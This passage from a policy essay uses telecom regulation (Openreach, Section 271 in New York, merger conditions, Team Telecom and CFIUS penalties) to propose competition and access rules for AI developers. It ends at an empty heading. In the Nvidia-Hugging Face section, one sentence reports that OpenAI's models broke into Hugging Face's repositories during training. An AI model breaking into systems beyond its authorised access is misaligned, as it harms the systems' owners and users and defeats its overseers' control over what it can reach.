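The FCC required telephone companies to put their competitive data business in a separate subsidiary but left the monopoly network in the parent company. Even if the subsidiary behaved honestly, the engineers who ran the network still worked for a company that benefited when the subsidiary won business. Ofcom instead separated the monopoly network, as Openreach, and changed what its managers earned bonuses for. This came closer to the source of the problem, since the people who run the network are the ones who can sabotage a competitor. But BT's board could still shape the network through its budget, which no bonus rule at Openreach could prevent.

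### Separating a model API from the products built on it

For the AI developer that sells both API access and its own coding assistant, the British approach seems the better starting point. The unit that serves the model would have its own managers, whose bonuses would depend on how well the unit served all customers. The coding assistant team would have to buy access from that unit the way outside customers do.

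Equivalence of inputs would then require the assistant to use the public API, with the same model versions and usage limits as competing assistants. When computing power was short, its requests would wait in the same queue as everyone else's. A neutrality rule for model APIs could require equal treatment without separation, but compliance would be harder for outsiders to check.

Training would be the hardest part to separate. The developer's researchers might train the next model on the exact tools that its assistant uses. Competitors would then receive the same model, but it would work best in the developer's product. As with MemoryCall, the favoritism would lie in what the company chooses to develop. Openreach had to receive and evaluate requests for new products in much the same way whether they came from BT or from a competitor. A developer could do the same for requests to improve the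 model, and an auditor could compare how often it accepted requests from its own team and from competitors. The assistant team would also have to give up its early access to unreleased models or share it with competitors.

Customer records would also have to be kept separate. API traffic shows which competing assistants are growing and what their users ask for, so the coding team should not see any of it. The rules should not rely on the default the FCC chose for small telephone customers. BT's experience suggests starting early, because separating shared computer systems took the longest.

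Charging the assistant the same API price as competitors would not stop the developer from undercutting them, because the money only moves from one part of the developer to another. The developer could sell the assistant for $20 a month to people who use $60 worth of API access, and competitors who pay the full API price could not match it. The FCC's price caps would not help, since they worked by limiting what telephone customers paid and nobody limits API prices. The developer would need to publish separate accounts for the assistant, with model access recorded at the API price, so that a regulator could see whether the assistant was being sold at a loss, though a loss might still be an ordinary attempt to win customers.

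Staff who look for misuse would need to examine traffic from both the developer's own products and its API customers, because an attacker may use both. BT's undertakings handled similar needs by listing the jobs whose holders could see information from both sides of the separation, training those people and letting the Equality of Access Board review the list. The undertakings also exempted security matters from equal treatment. An AI developer would need the same exemption, but it would be the easiest one to abuse, since the developer could describe almost any delay in serving a competitor as a safety check. An outside reviewer should therefore see each delay, the stated reason for it, and how the developer treated its own product in the same week.

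## Permission after passing a test: how the Bell companies re-entered long distance

Separation rules let a company into a neighboring market and then try to prevent misconduct. Congress reversed the order in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The regional Bell companies wanted to sell long-distance service, which the 1982 decree had forbidden. Section 271 of the act let them do so only after they had opened their local networks to competitors.

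A Bell company could sell long distance outside its own region immediately, since it had no local monopoly there. To sell it inside its region, the company needed permission for each state and had to convince the FCC that it met a 14-point checklist, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. Some points were simple, such as listing competitors' customers in the white pages and giving them 911 service. The harder ones required the company to lease parts of its network to competitors without discrimination, including the line into each customer's home and the switches that route calls.

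The FCC had 90 days to decide on each application, and it had to consult the state regulator and the Attorney General first. It had to give the Attorney General's opinion "substantial weight" but could reject it. Congress barred the FCC from lengthening or shortening the checklist. If a company later stopped meeting the conditions for approval, the FCC could fine it, or suspend or revoke its permission.

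The FCC rejected the early applications, including those for Michigan and South Carolina and two for Louisiana. By the time of its second Louisiana application, BellSouth had leased 107 local lines to competitors in the whole state. Some of the Bell companies also challenged the law in court, arguing that it punished them by name, and lost in 1998.

### New York's test

Bell Atlantic, which served New York and later became Verizon through a merger, gave the state's Public Service Commission a draft application in February 1997. That July a state administrative judge found that the company had not shown it could serve competitors on time and on equal terms. In April 1998 Bell Atlantic promised to pay for an outside test of its ordering systems and to accept automatic penalties if service to competitors got worse after approval.

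A competitor could not sell local service without ordering systems. When a household switched to a competitor that leased Bell Atlantic's lines, the competitor sent an electronic order, and Bell Atlantic had to confirm it, make the change and report that it had done so. If Bell Atlantic lost the order, the household would probably blame the competitor.

The accounting firm KPMG ran the test by posing as a new competitor. Hewlett-Packard built the software that connected KPMG to Bell Atlantic, as a real entrant would have had to do. The two firms sent in test orders and reported faults, which Bell Atlantic fixed before being tested again. Bell Atlantic's *Benefits of Open Local Telephone Market Should Be Extended to New York* announced that the company's systems had met 850 of 855 criteria.

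The test behind that score had gaps. The Department of Justice (1999) praised the test but noted that it concentrated on computer systems, while Bell Atlantic's staff still processed many orders by hand. KPMG also had not tested orders for lines that could carry high-speed internet service. MCI WorldCom, a competitor, said that running its own systems alongside Bell Atlantic's in New York had exposed problems that KPMG's testing alone would have missed.

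The state commission recommended approval after two and a half years of review, but the Justice Department did not. It found that Bell Atlantic had done "most -- but not all" of what was needed, and doubted that its electronic systems were stable. The department agreed that the government should not keep moving the finish line, but said that applicants had to cross it, "not merely come within sight of it". It wanted the remaining faults fixed before Bell Atlantic entered long distance, since a company has less reason to fix them afterward.

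In December 1999 the FCC approved Bell Atlantic's application to offer long distance in New York, the first such application to succeed. The FCC's *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999) explains that the agency judged the record as a whole and did not let any single weakness decide the outcome. Unlike in earlier cases, the market also had real competitors, which served about 1.1 million lines in the state.

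### Measuring equal treatment

The state commission made Bell Atlantic report 152 measurements of its service every month. For work that Bell Atlantic did only for competitors, the commission set fixed targets. For example, Bell Atlantic had to provide space for competitors' equipment in its exchanges within 76 days, and the FCC expected it to meet that deadline 95 percent of the time. For work that Bell Atlantic also did for its own customers, competitors were entitled to equal service, known as parity.

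Parity is hard to check because service varies by chance. Competitors' customers might wait longer in March simply because they happened to place more difficult orders that month. New York therefore used a statistic called the modified z-score, which a group of competitors had proposed and Bell Atlantic had accepted. For a waiting time, it is:

$$z = \frac{m_I - m_C}{s_I\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_C}+\frac{1}{N_I}}}$$

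Here $m_I$ and $m_C$ are the average waits for the company's own customers and for competitors' customers, and $N_I$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of orders in each group. The standard deviation $s_I$ measures how much waits vary among the company's own customers. The denominator, called the standard error, estimates how far apart the two averages would typically be by chance if the company treated everyone alike. A negative score means that competitors' customers waited longer.

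Suppose Bell Atlantic filled 10,000 orders for its own customers in an average of 5.0 days, with a standard deviation of 3 days, and 400 orders for competitors in an average of 5.3 days. The standard error is 3 × √(1/400 + 1/10,000), or about 0.153 days. The gap is −0.3 days, so the score is −0.3 ÷ 0.153, or about −1.96.

The FCC treated a score below −1.645 as statistically significant, because equal treatment would produce one that low only 5 percent of the time. The number of orders affects the result a great deal:

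| Competitors' orders | Competitors' average wait | Standard error | z-score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 days | 0.301 days | −1.00 | No |
| 400 | 5.3 days | 0.153 days | −1.96 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 5.07 days | 0.042 days | −1.65 | Yes |

A small competitor could therefore suffer the same delay as a large one without being able to prove it. In the last row the delay is less than two hours, which few customers would notice. For this reason the FCC did not treat a significant score as proof of discrimination, but also asked whether the gap was large enough to matter.

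The formula uses only the company's own standard deviation. A standard test would also use the competitors', which could reward a company for serving them erratically. If the waits for the competitors' 400 orders had a standard deviation of 9 days instead of 3, one common version of the standard test would give a score of about −0.67, which looks harmless, while the modified score would still be −1.96.

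AT&T wanted a lower threshold for finding a difference, arguing that −1.645 protected Bell Atlantic from false accusations better than it protected competitors from undetected discrimination. The FCC liked the idea of balancing the two errors but said AT&T had not shown that its proposed threshold would do so. Even at −1.645, if New York had applied the test to 122 measures, about six would have failed each month by chance alone.

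### Automatic payments

New York attached financial penalties to 122 of the measures. A z-score below −1.645 counted as −2 on the state's scale. A weaker warning, which would occur about a fifth of the time even under equal treatment, counted as −1, and the state erased it if the next two months were clean. Competitors received bill credits for poor results without having to sue or file a complaint, and Bell Atlantic could not recover the credits by raising its customers' rates. The state's staff recalculated Bell Atlantic's figures from the raw data.

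The credits could reach $269 million a year, or 36 percent of what Bell Atlantic had earned from local service in New York in 1998. MCI WorldCom argued that this maximum was too low because Bell Atlantic could gain more than $600 million a year from discriminating. The FCC answered that the credits did not have to outweigh that gain by themselves, because Bell Atlantic also faced federal penalties, claims under its contracts and antitrust suits.

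### Lost orders

When Bell Atlantic began selling long-distance service in New York on January 5, 2000, its competitors were already complaining that their orders were disappearing. They filed trouble reports on 33,000 orders in November 1999, 60,000 in December and more than 86,000 in January, according to the FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000).

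The failures suggest that the Justice Department was right to doubt the systems. They do not show that Bell Atlantic reduced its efforts after winning approval, because trouble reports were already climbing while the FCC was considering the application.

The monthly measurements also contributed to the problem. The regular measure of how quickly Bell Atlantic confirmed orders covered only confirmed orders, so an order that the company lost and never confirmed did not count as late. The FCC's settlement with the company added a measure of prompt confirmations and rejections as a share of all orders received.

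The FCC called this settlement a consent decree, although no judge entered it. Bell Atlantic paid the Treasury $3 million, about 0.4 percent of its 1998 profit on local service in New York, and began reporting its performance every week. If its average score stayed below 90 percent for two weeks in a row, it owed $4 million, then $8 million for a third week and $12 million for a fourth. It could avoid each payment if it stopped marketing long distance and signing up new customers until it had met the target for two weeks in a row. The settlement would end once Bell Atlantic had met stricter targets for four weeks, or slightly looser ones for twelve. Separately, the state made the company liable to competitors for $10 million.

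Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented. When the FCC approved the application, it said that a systemic failure of these notices would break the conditions, and she wanted Bell Atlantic to show why the agency should not suspend its right to take new long-distance customers. Her position was more consistent with the FCC's warnings than the settlement was, but the settlement worked quickly. The agency opened its investigation in February, settled in March and ended the settlement in June, after Bell Atlantic met the targets. By comparison, Hush-A-Phone waited seven years for its first decision.

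Besides the fines, Bell Atlantic had another reason to fix the problem, since it still needed approval in other states. Channel Futures' *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y* reported that the company moved staff and money to New York from Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which delayed testing in those three states.

### Why antitrust law did not help

The day after the settlement, a New York law firm that bought its local telephone service from AT&T sued Bell Atlantic. The firm claimed that Bell Atlantic had violated the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization by mishandling competitors' orders to discourage customers from switching. Bell Atlantic had become Verizon by the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). All nine justices agreed that the suit failed, and five joined Justice Antonin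 Scalia's opinion explaining why.

Scalia began with the 1996 act, which stated that it did not change the antitrust laws. Verizon was therefore not immune from them, but a breach of the act's sharing duties was not automatically an antitrust violation. The law firm had to show that Verizon's conduct would have been illegal without the act.

Antitrust law generally does not require even a monopolist to help its competitors. The best-known exception came from a case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. One resort had voluntarily sold a joint ticket with a smaller competitor, then stopped, and would not sell its lift tickets to the competitor even at full retail price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that it was trying to destroy the competitor. Verizon leased parts of its network to competitors only because the law required it to, at a regulated price, and it did not offer those parts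 to the public. Its reluctance to lease them therefore did not suggest the same motive.

The Court also declined to create a new exception. The FCC and the state had already investigated and penalized Verizon, so an antitrust suit would add little. It could also do harm, because judges would have to decide many technical disputes about orders and could mistakenly punish ordinary competition.

The ruling weakened the arrangement the FCC had approved in 1999, when the agency cited possible antitrust suits as one reason that $269 million was enough. Competitors could still go to regulators or enforce their contracts, but they could no longer expect triple damages for lost orders.

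An AI developer that cut off a competing coding assistant might be in a weaker legal position than Verizon was in *Trinko*. The developer already sells API access to the public at a price it chose, so refusing one customer because it competes would look more like the *Aspen* case. No regulator is in charge of access to models, either. Verizon's lawyer later told a House subcommittee that the result in *Trinko* did not depend on regulation. He has a point about the *Aspen* exception, since the Court distinguished that case mainly by how Verizon had come to deal with competitors. But the Court relied heavily on the regulators when it refused to create a new exception, so whether to create one is a more open question for AI. A competitor would still first have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, and the Court described *Aspen* as at or near the limit of liability.

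### Whether competition lasted

By the end of 2003 the Bell companies had permission to sell long distance in every state they served. Competition for households in their local markets did not last in the form Congress had expected.

When Bell Atlantic applied to offer long distance in New York, competitors served about 237,000 residential lines there, about 85 percent of them over Bell Atlantic's own network. They served most of their business lines with their own equipment. Competition for households was therefore fragile, because it depended on leasing rules that courts repeatedly rejected as too broad. After another court defeat in 2004, the FCC phased out the most popular arrangement, which combined a leased line with leased switching. The Bell companies' 2005 deals to buy AT&T and MCI then removed two of the strongest challengers in New York.

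Former officials and scholars disagreed about this record when the act turned 30. In the volume Jamison edited, Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the act passed, defends the leasing and pricing rules as necessary for competition. Jamison and Adam Thierer call them the act's least successful part. John Mayo points to lower prices and more than $2 trillion of private investment since 1996, but warns that the internet and mobile phones arrived at the same time, so the act's contribution is hard to measure. *Governing the AI transition* (Brookings, 2026) concludes that "scale won", because much of the old AT&T has reassembled, but still recommends starting AI regulation with nondiscriminatory access to models and computing power.

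Most of this disagreement is about the leasing rules, which bound the Bell companies whether or not they applied to sell long distance. Section 271 gave the companies an incentive to follow those rules. It worked fairly well, at least in New York, where Bell Atlantic spent years building and repairing systems whose main purpose was to help its competitors. If leasing was a poor route to lasting competition, a better checklist might have used the same leverage to achieve more.

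### Why the gate worked

Section 271 let the Bell companies earn something they wanted, permission to enter long distance, by opening their networks. Under the 1982 decree, a company seeking entry had to show that its monopoly power could not harm competition in long distance, and whether it could do so depended largely on technology and on what competitors built. Regulatory delay usually favors the incumbent, but under section 271 a company that delayed opening its network also delayed its own entry.

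Congress had fixed the checklist, which made the offer believable. A company might not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on new systems if the FCC could add a fifteenth requirement after the work was done. But New York's commission kept adjusting how it measured compliance. When the FCC approved the application, the commission was still developing standards for high-speed internet lines, which it planned to add to the payment plan later.

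Outside testers gave the FCC evidence that did not come from Bell Atlantic or its competitors, who all had reasons to exaggerate. The testers' work was useful mainly because it began more than a year before the FCC's 90-day review, under a state commission that could make Bell Atlantic fix the problems they found. The FCC could not have organized such a test in 90 days.

The test's main weakness was that permission to sell long distance could be granted only once in each state. Revoking it would have hurt customers who had signed up in good faith, so the FCC planned to freeze new sales instead of cutting anyone off. The permission was also losing value, since mobile and internet services were making long distance disappear as a separate business. Anyone designing a similar test for releasing AI models would have to consider how long the developer will want the permission it offers.

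## Promises attached to telecom mergers

The Bell companies opened their networks because they wanted a permission that only the government could give. A company that wants to buy another is in a similar position. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agency reviewing the deal wants more documents, the wait can last a year. To block the deal, the agency only has to show that it may harm competition. The companies often cannot keep their financing and staff in place through a trial, so they offer promises to avoid one.

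The FCC has more leverage than the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department must persuade a judge to block a deal, but a merger that transfers FCC licenses cannot close until the FCC agrees that the transfer serves the public interest. That standard is broad enough for the FCC to seek promises that have little to do with competition.

### Comcast and NBCUniversal

In December 2009 Comcast, the largest American cable company, agreed to take majority control of NBCUniversal. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* says that Comcast's rivals needed NBCUniversal's programming to compete. If a satellite company refused to pay more for NBC's channels and lost them, some of its customers would switch to Comcast. Comcast could therefore ask for a higher price than an independent owner could.

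The government approved the deal in January 2011 with conditions that lasted seven years:

- **Program access.** A cable or satellite company that could not agree on a price with Comcast could demand arbitration, and Comcast had to keep supplying the channels in the meantime. Each side submitted a final offer and the arbitrator chose one of them, which discouraged extreme offers.
- **Online video.** Comcast had to license programming to online services on terms like those it gave cable and satellite companies, or like those the services had obtained from other programmers. It also gave up its management rights in the streaming service Hulu.
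- **Retaliation.** Comcast could not punish companies for dealing with its online rivals or for using the conditions.

Judge Richard Leon, who reviewed the Justice Department's part of the agreement, doubted that arbitration without an appeal served the public interest and that the department had enough power to enforce the terms. He approved the decree but required reports on how it was working and hearings to discuss them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2011).

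The longest public fight was over a simpler condition. Comcast now owned CNBC and MSNBC, so the FCC required it to include independent news channels in any "neighborhood" where it grouped news channels together. Bloomberg complained in June 2011 that Comcast had left out its business news channel. Comcast replied that the condition covered only neighborhoods it created after the merger, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). However, the condition applied to channels that Comcast grouped "now or in the future". The companies also disagreed about how many channels made a neighborhood.

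FCC staff ruled mostly for Bloomberg in May 2012, and Cablefax reported that Comcast had moved Bloomberg's channel into 126 neighborhoods by July 1. But the staff suspended other parts of the ruling until the commissioners could review it. Bloomberg protested that the delay was using up the condition's seven years, according to Next TV's *Bloomberg Wants FCC Action on Comcast Neighborhooding Compliant*. The commissioners affirmed the ruling in September 2013, agreeing in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that four news channels within any five adjacent positions made a neighborhood, regardless of when Comcast had created it. One more sentence in the original merger order would have settled that question, which took 27 months to resolve, about a third of the condition's term.

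The FCC enforced a more specific promise faster. Comcast had agreed to sell broadband without television for $49.95 a month. After the FCC found that Comcast was barely advertising the offer, the company paid $800,000 in 2012 and had to keep the offer for an extra year.

### Did the Comcast conditions work?

Few companies used the arbitration process. An online start-up called Project Concord won an award against NBCUniversal in 2012, but FCC staff reversed part of it. Small cable operators complained that arbitration cost too much. The low use may mean that the process was failing, or that the threat of arbitration was keeping prices reasonable.

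The best evidence comes from the Justice Department's 2018 attempt to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, another owner of television channels. Dennis Carlton, an economist testifying for AT&T, found no sign that Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal had raised the prices rivals paid for NBCUniversal's channels. The department replied that the arbitration conditions on that purchase might explain this, though in the same case it was arguing that AT&T's offer of arbitration was not good enough. Judge Leon let the merger proceed. Carlton's finding could mean that the conditions worked or that the Comcast merger never needed them, and there is no version of that deal without conditions to compare it with.

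The FCC's conditions expired in January 2018 and the Justice Department's that September. The department told Comcast it would keep watching, and an association of small cable operators soon asked it to open an investigation. Comcast still owned NBCUniversal and had the same reason to favor it. Nothing in the deal had made that incentive likely to fade within seven years, so seven-year conditions were a poor fit. The conflict over news channels ended only in January 2026, when Comcast spun off CNBC and MSNBC into a separate company.

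### T-Mobile, Sprint and the fourth network

T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, which closed in April 2020, reduced the number of national mobile networks from four to three. The Justice Department's remedy was to set up Dish, a satellite television company that owned a lot of unused radio spectrum but had no mobile customers, as a new fourth competitor. A group of states sued to block the merger and argued that this remedy was inadequate, but Judge Victor Marrero ruled against them, partly because he expected Dish to succeed.

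A court-appointed monitoring trustee reported on whether the companies kept their promises. Dish also promised the FCC that it would meet construction deadlines or pay up to $2.2 billion.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| T-Mobile sells Sprint's prepaid brands, including Boost Mobile, to Dish for $1.4 billion | Completed in July 2020, with about nine million customers |
| T-Mobile carries Dish's customers on its own network for seven years | T-Mobile did so, but Dish made AT&T its main network partner in 2021 |
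| T-Mobile offers Dish some of Sprint's spectrum for about $3.6 billion | Dish did not buy it |
| Dish's 5G network reaches 20 percent of the population by June 2022 and 70 percent by June 2023 | Dish met both deadlines |
| Dish becomes a fourth national competitor | It abandoned its own network in 2025 |

Boost had lost about two million customers by the end of 2024. In August 2025 Dish's parent, EchoStar, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to serve Boost's customers mainly over AT&T's network. In September it agreed to sell more spectrum to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The United States was back to three national networks before the decree expired.

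The construction deadlines were easy to check, but they measured how many people Dish's signal could reach, so Dish could meet them while losing customers. The remedy also made Dish depend on T-Mobile, a competitor. T-Mobile planned to shut down Sprint's old 3G network at the start of 2022, when many of Dish's Boost customers still had phones that needed it. The Justice Department objected, and T-Mobile delayed the shutdown by three months.

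Dish also started with too little. In a 2017 study of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012, the FTC found that every sale of a complete, working business had preserved competition, but sales of selected assets had succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. Dish received brands, customers and the right to use another company's network, and it had to borrow heavily to build its own. Interest rates then rose sharply.

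EchoStar blamed the government for the final collapse. In May 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr opened an inquiry into whether the company was using its spectrum adequately, after SpaceX complained that it was not. EchoStar said the uncertainty made it impossible to keep investing, and SpaceX bought some of its licenses. Carr had a fair point that valuable spectrum was carrying little traffic, but the FCC was pressing the company that the government had chosen in 2019 to restore competition. The Justice Department had similarly turned against the bans on the Bell companies.

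Whether customers paid more is uncertain. The government's index of wireless prices stayed roughly flat in the years after the merger while most other prices rose. Customers of AT&T and Verizon sued, arguing that prices would have fallen if Sprint had survived, and in 2023 a federal judge in Chicago let their case go forward.

### Conditions as political leverage

Merger review lets officials obtain promises without proving a violation, including promises they could not win in court. In the lobbying behind the 1956 decree, a company tried to use political contacts to soften a remedy. In 2025, officials were the ones putting pressure on companies.

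Verizon wanted to buy Frontier, a broadband company, for $20 billion. On May 15, 2025, it wrote to the FCC that it would end its diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and the FCC approved the deal the next day. In July the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised not to have such programs and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented.

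Carr argued that these programs discriminate by race and sex, that the FCC has long policed job discrimination by its licensees, and that ending discrimination serves the public interest. But if a program broke the law, the FCC could have brought a case and proved it. With $20 billion at stake, Verizon had no reason to make the agency do so. Because Verizon agreed, nobody was in a good position to appeal. The Tunney Act does not apply to the FCC.

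Republican and Democratic officials have both used merger reviews to obtain promises from telecom companies. In 2011 Comcast won approval for its merger after promising more diversity, including new channels with minority owners or operators.

The FTC case came closer to ordinary antitrust. Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest advertising groups, merged in a $13.5 billion deal. The FTC's 2025 consent order barred the combined company from steering advertising away from publishers because of their political views, unless an individual advertiser asked it to. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that agencies had already coordinated through industry groups to deny money to disfavored publishers, and that having fewer agencies after the merger would make collusion easier.

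Preventing collusion is a normal purpose of merger review, so the FTC's order was related to the merger, unlike the FCC's demands. But the order singled out boycotts made for political reasons, and the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects some political boycotts. Elon Musk's platform X, which had sued advertisers over an alleged boycott in 2024, also stood to benefit from the order.

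An AI developer would be vulnerable to the same pressure. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could ask for different ones before clearing the developer's next acquisition. The developer might well agree, and users would probably never learn why the answers had changed. This would be harder if agencies had to explain in writing how each condition addresses a harm from the merger, and if a judge could review the explanation.

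### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, where more than 18 million people share open AI models and data. In Nvidia's announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every builder, that developers could use any cloud or chip, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required".

The Justice Department is asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department has also looked at Nvidia's earlier purchases, including SchedMD, which makes open-source software for supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued open access in that deal too. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its other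 products, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which relays a Reuters report.

In Europe the obstacle is jurisdiction. As Bologa explains, the European Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year. The Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai at Italy's request and cleared it without conditions. Nvidia is challenging the Commission's right to review that purchase, and a ruling is due in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal by the same route. Ten civil society groups have still asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal, warning that Europe could swap dependence on other countries' models for dependence on Nvidia's chips.

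Nvidia's two main promises need different treatment. Nvidia profits when people run open models on its chips, so it has its own reason to keep the platform open to every model. But it also has an interest in the platform favoring its chips over competitors' chips. If Hugging Face offered a one-click way to run a model that worked smoothly on Nvidia's chips but arrived six months later for AMD's, Nvidia would still have kept its literal promise, because it would not have required anyone to use its hardware.

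A binding condition could cover that gap. The government can most easily get one before the deal closes, which Nvidia expects to happen in the first half of 2027. Without one, Nvidia's promise remains voluntary.

Parts of the promise are also easy to test. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian software firm noze, proposes three checks that outsiders could make from the code: whether users can still point their software at a copy of the platform hosted elsewhere, whether the interface that existing software depends on stays the same, and whether model pages still accept instructions for running a model on any company's chips. The last check matters because copying a model's weights does not copy the instructions on its page.

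One argument against a condition is that models can be copied, so a developer who dislikes Nvidia's management can host them elsewhere. A telephone customer in 1970 could not switch local lines in the same way. Grebenchtchikova, in *How the Nvidia-Hugging Face deal has opened Europe's path*, accepts that neutrality is a valid concern but argues that Nvidia's money would make the platform safer and more reliable, and that Europe should clear the deal. Detailed rules could also slow repairs, and the platform must be free to block dangerous uploads quickly. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's repositories during training in the summer of 2026.

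A short condition seems better than a blog post or a long rulebook. It could make noze's three checks binding, ban ranking models lower in search because they are built for other chips, and require any feature that runs models to open to rival chipmakers on the same day as Nvidia. An arbitrator could settle disputes within weeks, advised by technical experts like those courts appointed in the Microsoft and Google cases. To avoid Comcast's problem, the condition should last until Nvidia shows it no longer dominates AI chips, with a review every few years.

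### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

Many of the closest ties in AI, such as the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, are not mergers. The FTC's staff study found that these deals gave the cloud companies rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, to sensitive technical information. The deals also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds.

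Defenders argue that the arrangement is efficient. A cloud company will not spend billions on data centers for one customer unless that customer commits to using them, and a start-up cannot pay for them in advance. The investment solves both problems. It also gave Google two well-funded competitors in AI models. Some restrictions also loosened without a regulator's order. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, and days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. Anthropic's models are available on all three large clouds.

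This record is good evidence against forcing the partners apart or dictating their prices, although much of the competition it reflects is among companies that own stakes in each other. The remaining, narrower worries are that a cloud company might serve the developer it partly owns before that developer's rivals when chips are scarce, and that it might learn the rivals' plans from how much computing power they reserve. A rule that keeps customers' confidential information from the investment team would address the second worry with little burden.

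Merger agencies cannot easily impose even that rule, because a partnership that falls short of a merger may never need their approval. Britain's competition authority examined the Microsoft, Amazon and Google deals and concluded that it could not review any of them as mergers. Companies can also structure deals to avoid review. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip company Groq and hired its top executives without buying the company. Stan reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia did so to avoid a merger review.

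## Security agreements with telephone companies

T-Mobile also had to sign a national security agreement to buy Sprint, because the German company Deutsche Telekom would own a large part of the merged business. The antitrust decree dealt with competition and left security to other agencies, as is usual. The emergency contact center in the 1982 decree was an exception. American officials have otherwise imposed duties to prevent harm mostly through statutes, license conditions and regulators' settlements.

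The oldest of these duties come from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires carriers to build networks that police with legal authorization can tap. The three large mobile carriers handle thousands of law enforcement requests a day, and Lawrence concludes that an industry with several competitors can cooperate on security if companies and governments invest in it. But police notice when a carrier ignores a request, whereas a failure to keep out intruders can stay hidden for months.

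### Team Telecom

When a company with foreign owners holding 10 percent or more applies for certain telecom licenses, the FCC asks security agencies for their views. President Trump's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) turned the agencies' informal group, known as Team Telecom, into a formal committee. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are members. According to the Department of Justice's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*, the committee has 120 days for a first review and 90 more if it finds a risk. It can then recommend that the FCC deny the license, grant it or grant it with conditions.

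The conditions usually take the form of a letter of agreement. A typical letter contains several promises:

- The company appoints a security officer whom the government can reject.
- It gets the government's approval before foreign employees can reach its network or customer records.
- It reports breaches promptly and files a compliance report every year.
- It lets officials inspect its premises and, in some cases, pays for an outside audit.
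- It accepts that the government may ask the FCC to revoke its license if it breaks the agreement.

According to the law firm HWG (2020), until 2020 the agencies sought to revoke a license only when a company had broken its agreement. The executive order lets them review an existing license for new risks even if the company has complied with its agreement or never had one. Oriishi compared FCC license records from 2001 to 2022 and found that the formal committee had used both new powers, revoking licenses that had no agreement attached and reassessing agreements already in force.

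The FCC took decades to start enforcing the letters, and enforcement has been mild. In June 2024 it settled with Liberty Latin America for breaking the customer-privacy promises in its 2020 letter, according to JD Supra's *Data Security Is National Security*. In January 2026 the satellite company Marlink agreed to pay $175,000 and tighten its controls on foreign employees' access after breaking a 2022 letter, according to Pillsbury. The Justice Department had referred the case to the FCC. White & Case's *FCC announces first-ever Team Telecom enforcement* (2026) calls the Marlink case the first time the FCC had enforced such an agreement, but the Liberty Latin America settlement came earlier.

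### T-Mobile's $60 million penalty

T-Mobile made its 2018 agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses in any industry. It is separate from Team Telecom, but Team Telecom's members also belong to it.

CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. It fined the company $60 million, its largest penalty ever. T-Mobile said technical problems while it was absorbing Sprint had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. Sweeting reports in *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations* that the data went to the wrong law enforcement agency, and that T-Mobile stressed no hacker was involved. CFIUS still concluded the violations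 had harmed national security, which could be true even on T-Mobile's account, because sending a request to the wrong agency could reveal who was under investigation.

The published accounts don't describe exactly how the government found out about the unauthorized data access. According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), CFIUS complained that some reports came late, while T-Mobile said it had reported the problem "in a timely manner". This suggests the government relied at least partly on the company to report itself. Neither side mentions an audit or inspection that uncovered the problem. The public learned of it in August 2024, three years after the last incident, when CFIUS listed the penalty on its website.

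CFIUS was unusually open in disclosing its $60 million fine against T-Mobile. It had announced only two penalties in its nearly 50-year history before 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024), and it had never before named a company it penalized, according to Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). Secrecy protects sensitive details, but it also keeps other companies from learning which mistakes to avoid. The fine was only about a quarter of one day's revenue for T-Mobile.

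### The FCC's data-breach decrees

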